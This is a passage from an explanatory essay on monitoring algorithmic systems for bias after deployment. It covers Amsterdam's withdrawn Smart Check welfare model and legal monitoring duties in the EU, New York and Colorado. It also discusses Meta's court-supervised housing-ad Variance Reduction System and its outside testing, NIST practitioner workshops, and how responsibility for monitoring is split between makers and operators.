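Some objections to a system are not about the size of a gap. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data to find possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Reweighting wouldn't have resolved the court's objection. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a collection of cases in which organizations abandoned algorithms, also includes an algorithm that Idaho used to set care budgets for people with disabilities. A lawsuit forced the state to make the algorithm public, and the court found it unconstitutional and arbitrary.

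Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, had a similar objection to Smart Check. He doubted that a city may use records of past behavior to judge what its residents will do. He also predicted that, in practice, a model reweighted by nationality could still treat migrant women unfairly, and that if the city corrected this, the model could still be unfair to migrant women in certain postal codes. An operator can keep dividing people into smaller groups until it has too few cases to detect bias.

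That problem alone doesn't justify withdrawing a model, because human decisions share it. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had never systematically tried to correct. These are good reasons to compare a model with the process that would replace it.

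Smart Check also did poorly in that comparison. It was biased in the same directions as the caseworkers and led to more people being investigated for little or no gain in accuracy. The city was therefore right to stop using it on real applicants, even without knowing why the gap had reversed. Staff had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city could have allowed this while caseworkers made all the decisions, as in the first round of tests. It is debatable whether that was worth more of investigators' time, since the model had shown so little benefit.

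An operator should withdraw a system if its purpose is unlawful or the people entitled to decide have rejected it. It should also withdraw one if the labels are unreliable and it can't get better ones, or if successive repairs move the harm between groups without reducing the total. In the last case, the operator should set a limit on repairs before making the first one, because staff who have spent years on a model can always argue for another. The limit may be higher for a system with a greater benefit, so a tool that finds dangerous tumors may deserve a third repair when one that saves an office a few hours doesn't.

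An operator that withdraws a system still has to keep its records in case people contest past decisions, and measure the process that replaces it by the same standard. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions but has postponed it several times. The national register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still contains the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally and picks applications better than staff do. Another city that consulted the register would not learn about the reversal there.

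## Who has to keep monitoring, and who does?

Amsterdam chose to try Smart Check on live applications, and stopped when the results were bad. An operator less interested in whether its system is biased may not check unless a law or a court requires it. Existing legal duties to check differ in what triggers a check, what the checker examines and who sees the result.

### What triggers a legal check?

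| Duty | Trigger | What the checker examines | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | None; the provider collects data throughout the system's lifetime | Performance and compliance with the Act | The provider, and authorities on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | A substantial modification of the system | Compliance with the Act's requirements | The provider, and sometimes an outside assessor |
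| New York City, Local Law 144 | A year since the last audit | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | The public, in a summary |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Deployment, each year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | The risk of discrimination | The operator, and the state attorney general on request |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An adverse decision about a person | The reasons for that decision | That person |
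| US settlement with Meta | Four months since the last report | Whether housing ads reach a representative audience | An outside reviewer and the Justice Department |

The EU duties in the table fall on the provider of a high-risk system. The date they start to apply depends on the kind of system.

Since July 5, 2023, New York City has enforced a law that lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law sets no maximum gap between groups, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants may still be able to sue under other laws.

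Colorado's 2024 act required more of operators, but on May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Liu, who compares these laws in the Cook County study, the new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to manage risk. It focuses on notice, explanations of adverse outcomes and human review.

None of these laws would reliably have caught the warehouse company's problem in time. Its supplier shipped a faulty update in June, and over the summer 80 women and 20 men missed interviews as a result. If the company's New York audit took place each January, the next one would have come five months after the summer ended. Colorado's 90-day period would have run into September, and it would have applied only if the update counted as a substantial modification. In the EU, a change counts as substantial only if the provider hadn't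 planned for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the system's purpose, so a routine update to a résumé parser might not qualify. Article 72 could have led the supplier to notice sooner, but only if its monitoring plan tracked selection rates by sex, because the article doesn't specify what should prompt a review.

Colorado's new law might work better for some of the rejected applicants. A woman told she had too little experience could notice that the software had missed her part-time job, and ask a person to look again. But she couldn't tell from her own case that women had lost four times as many interviews as men because of the fault.

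The laws also don't require a new check when the caseload changes or when people come to judge bias differently, which are two of the causes of failure. Court settlements can be narrower still. One with SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, requires a third party to validate any new screening score before the company uses it, which guards against a bad release but not against fairness drift afterwards.

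### Housing ads under court oversight

The most detailed monitoring duty in the table comes from a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's software discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics when it chose which users saw housing ads. This can happen even if an advertiser targets everyone in a city, because the software decides which of them see the ad. Meta denied liability but settled the same day. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty at the time, and promised to build a Variance Reduction System.

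The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the baseline as the ad's eligible audience. These are the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. Users who see more ads count for more. Variance then measures how far the ad's actual displays depart from this baseline:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of displays|

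Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but 60% of an ad's displays go to women. Each sex's share of the displays differs from its share of the audience by 10 points, so the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. To reach zero, Meta would have to move 10% of all displays from women to men.

The agreement left the tolerance open, and would have lapsed if the two sides had failed to agree on one. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) reported targets for "coverage", the share of ads that stay within a given variance. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. These are the first and last steps for ads with more than 1,000 displays, with the results from Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

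| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| By sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| By estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| By estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

This is a complete fairness standard, with a metric, groups and a numerical tolerance. New York's law has no such tolerance. But the tolerance here is generous, since Meta could comply even if up to 19% of these ads had a variance by race above 10%.

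Meta's system combines the monitor and the repair. Whenever it could show a user an ad, the company holds an automatic auction in which each ad's score is

bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score

The Variance Reduction System measures a housing ad's variance at intervals and raises or lowers its bids to bring the audience closer to the baseline. The part that adjusts bids doesn't receive any individual's sex or race. To measure variance, Meta uses the sex people give in their profiles and estimates race from surnames and addresses.

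Automatic adjustment of this kind needs an outside check. Every four months, Meta had to report its coverage to the Justice Department and to Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the department accepted it. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and what it would do about it. Two misses in a row would have opened a dispute process that could end in court.

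Guidehouse recalculated the coverage for May to August 2024 and got exactly Meta's figures. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying numbers were right, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and had no individual records. The firm also built artificial data to test the method and found that the results were sensitive to the cut-off Meta used to assign people to racial groups, though it judged the cut-off reasonable. In another reporting period, Guidehouse recorded a much smaller margin: 58.8% of ads with at least 300 displays had a variance by race of 5% or less, against a target of 56.8%.

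### What paired ads revealed

Outsiders tested the same system without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, including ads for golf, a hair product and university courses, and labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and its audience came from North Carolina voter records, which give people's race and sex.

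The system met the settlement's requirements. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% for every unlabeled ad and below 10% for every labeled ad, with 15 of the labeled ads below 5%. These figures make the system look somewhat better than it was, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline and estimated it by averaging the audiences of the labeled ads. But the change is also clear in the raw audiences. The hair-product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the label and about 43% to 44% Black with it.

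Alongside this improvement, the labeled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost the advertiser 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared saw the ad less. Competing advertisers may account for some of the difference, since the two ads in each pair were shown to separate audiences. Still, narrowing a gap by showing housing ads to fewer people would do little to help anyone looking for a home.

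The settlement's metric counts displays rather than people, so it can miss a large difference in who sees an ad. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women each make up half of the baseline, the variance is zero. Coverage has a similar weakness because it counts a tiny campaign as much as a huge one. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all displays. If housing ads are similar, Meta could have met its target for race while leaving most displays uncorrected. The researchers describe this as a loophole but don't allege that Meta used it.

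When tested, an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The extra cost therefore seems to come from Meta's design, not from the goal of a balanced audience.

No court required Meta to extend the system to job and credit ads, but Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced a plan to do so. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, the audience was still 55% to 60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one ad on three audiences, so the result doesn't show how the voluntary version works in general. But Meta published no coverage targets for these ads, so outsiders have nothing to hold it to.

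### What happened when the oversight was due to end?

The court's oversight was to run through June 27, 2026. At one report every four months, about ten should have been due by then. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. The department last updated the page on January 21, 2025, so it gives no results for roughly the second half of the agreement. In April 2025, the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but that doesn't establish why the list stops there.

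Unless the two sides extended the agreement, it expired in late June 2026, and Meta has since been free to weaken the system or switch it off, as long as it obeys the Fair Housing Act. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published terms, compared the June 28 and August 1 versions of Meta's help page on housing, job and financial ads and found that two of 39 sentences had changed. Advertisers evidently still had to label such ads, but nobody can tell from a help page how the label affects the bids. A tester could find out by repeating the paired ads. All 36 pairs would cost $1,440 at the original budget, and the tester would need only an advertising account and a list of voters.

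### What do practitioners report?

A court case shows what one company did under pressure. To learn about ordinary practice, NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from its AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues combined their comments with a review of the literature that began with 23 papers and grew to 87. Two reviewers then sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring:

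- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: is the service consistent?
- Human factors: are the outputs good, and can people understand the system?
- Security: can the system withstand attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow laws and other rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Bias is not a separate category in this scheme. The codebook, which defines each category and gives sample quotations, doesn't mention bias or fairness. The closest passage elsewhere in the report is a participant's question, under large-scale impacts, about how to tell whether certain groups suffer more adverse events than others.

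A fairness gap could fall under at least three of the categories: functionality if the system is supposed to treat groups alike, compliance if the law limits the gap, and large-scale impact if it harms a whole community. If an organization gave each category to a different team, each team could easily expect another to measure the gap.

Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri offer a more practical arrangement in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics*, which Rao and colleagues cite. Their paper lists fairness metrics with accuracy and error rates as measurements of the model itself. The engineers who already track accuracy could then calculate it for each group. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test whether companies work this way.

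Workshop participants also complained that they had no trusted standards or tools. One said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how", and another asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial products. Participants wanted agreed thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. Without standards for monitoring bias, each operator has to choose its own metric, groups, tolerance and schedule, so outsiders cannot compare one operator's results with another's.

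The workshops can't show how many organizations monitor their systems, because NIST invited people who knew the subject and took notes on their comments rather than tallying their employers' practices. A company that had never looked at its system after release would have had little reason to attend. The report is better evidence of the obstacles facing organizations willing to monitor.

### Costs and incentives

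Monitoring takes computing power, people to review results and experts to interpret them. Participants found these experts hard to hire, and one said that an organization without them may have blind spots and be overconfident about what its monitor covers. Approval can also be slow. One participant described waiting months for permission to run studies that were officially exempt from full ethics review.

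Monitoring for bias takes work that checking speed or reliability doesn't. Somebody has to obtain people's sex or race lawfully, find out what happened to them, and explain any gap between groups. An operator may therefore measure whatever is easiest. Participants called this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. For example, an employer that already records applicants' sex might check for sex bias every week and never examine disability.

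They also worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have to meet a target for it. Meta's settlement illustrates the risk. The balance of an ad's displays across groups is a reasonable indication of who sees the ad as long as nobody is trying to improve that balance. Once a company has to meet a target for it, the company can do so by showing the ad repeatedly to the same few people.

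The larger difficulty is that the organization paying for monitoring often isn't the one that benefits. Participants said that suppliers have no reason to build monitoring into a product unless customers will pay for it, and that makers and users of AI have little incentive to worry about harm to other people. A company that discloses a problem may also invite lawsuits. New York's audit requirement counteracts these incentives by making it unlawful to use a hiring tool that hasn't been audited within the past year. Colorado's replacement law removes the equivalent pressure, since an operator can explain each decision to the person concerned without comparing results across groups.

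One participant asked how anyone could trust a company to monitor its own compliance. Meta's arrangement was better than self-assessment because the government could reject the reviewer and the court could enforce the targets. But a reviewer who sees only totals can't detect errors in the records behind them. Independent test ads would have partly addressed this problem, as Imana and colleagues suggest, and could have been included in each four-monthly report at modest cost.

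### Who is responsible, the maker or the user?

Suppose an employer uses a software company's product to summarize job applications, and the product relies on a chatbot model from a third company. The employer knows who applied and who got an interview, but it can't inspect or retrain the model. The model's maker can change it, but doesn't know what happened to the applicants and may have promised customers not to look at their data. The software company wrote the instructions the model follows, but may not see the applicants' sex or the model's training data.

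Each party could truthfully say that it lacked something it needed to find the bias. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants had no settled answer to who should monitor systems or who should fix the problems that monitoring finds. Models that anyone can download make this harder, because the maker may not know who is using them and can't recall them. Some employees also use chatbots on personal accounts, so an employer may not know which systems it should monitor.

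EU law gives the provider the main duty to monitor, and requires organizations that use a high-risk system to watch how it operates and tell the provider about risks. This division is sensible, but it works only if those organizations give the provider the right information. A warning that "something seems wrong with the summaries" is hard to act on. If they reported the number of applicants and interviews by sex for each software version, the provider could look for a cause without receiving anyone's application.

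The parties can settle much of this in the contract by specifying who calculates the fairness gap, how soon the supplier must announce an update, how long it must keep the old version, and who may switch the system off. The warehouse company could trace its fault because it still had the old version. A customer with less bargaining power may have to accept the supplier's terms.

### Should small operators be exempt?

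Continuous duties can burden small operators more heavily because much of the cost of an audit is fixed. An expert needs nearly as long to understand a system that assesses 200 people a year as one that assesses 20,000. The complaints about cost and hiring in the NIST workshops are consistent with this. But the workshop report gives no amounts and doesn't separate small organizations from large ones, so we can't tell from it how heavy the burden is or for what size of operator it becomes unreasonable.

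Colorado's 2024 act already exempted operators with fewer than 50 employees from the impact assessments, provided that they didn't train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. Concern for very small businesses was therefore a weak reason to drop the assessments for everyone.

There is also a statistical case for exempting small operators. With 30 applicants a month from the smaller group, the betting test needs ten months to collect the 300 pairs that reveal a 10-point gap. A small employer could pay for an audit every year and learn almost nothing from it. A supplier with 200 such customers could pool their results and collect 300 pairs in less than two days. The pooled results would reveal a fault in the shared software, such as a parser that drops part-time jobs, but not a bad cut-off chosen by one customer, so exempting small operators would still leave some bias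 undiscovered.

A threshold for who qualifies would reflect the potential harm better if it were based on how many people a system assesses and how much the decision matters to them, rather than on the number of employees. A recruitment agency with 20 staff could use software to screen 50,000 people a year, while a factory with 500 might hire a dozen.

Exempting small businesses doesn't necessarily protect them from the cost. Meta is one of the world's largest companies, but its advertisers paid for the correction. If the 12% increase that Imana and colleagues measured also applies to real housing ads, a landlord with a single apartment to rent out pays it too. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking the large company to report costs and the number of people reached, neither of which Guidehouse's reports had to cover.

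Almost any operator can afford some monitoring duties. A small employer can record which version of the software made each decision, keep applications for as long as the law allows, and send its supplier yearly totals for each group. These records would let the supplier find a fault that affects several customers and let the employer work out which applicants to contact, though they wouldn't prove that the employer's hiring was fair.
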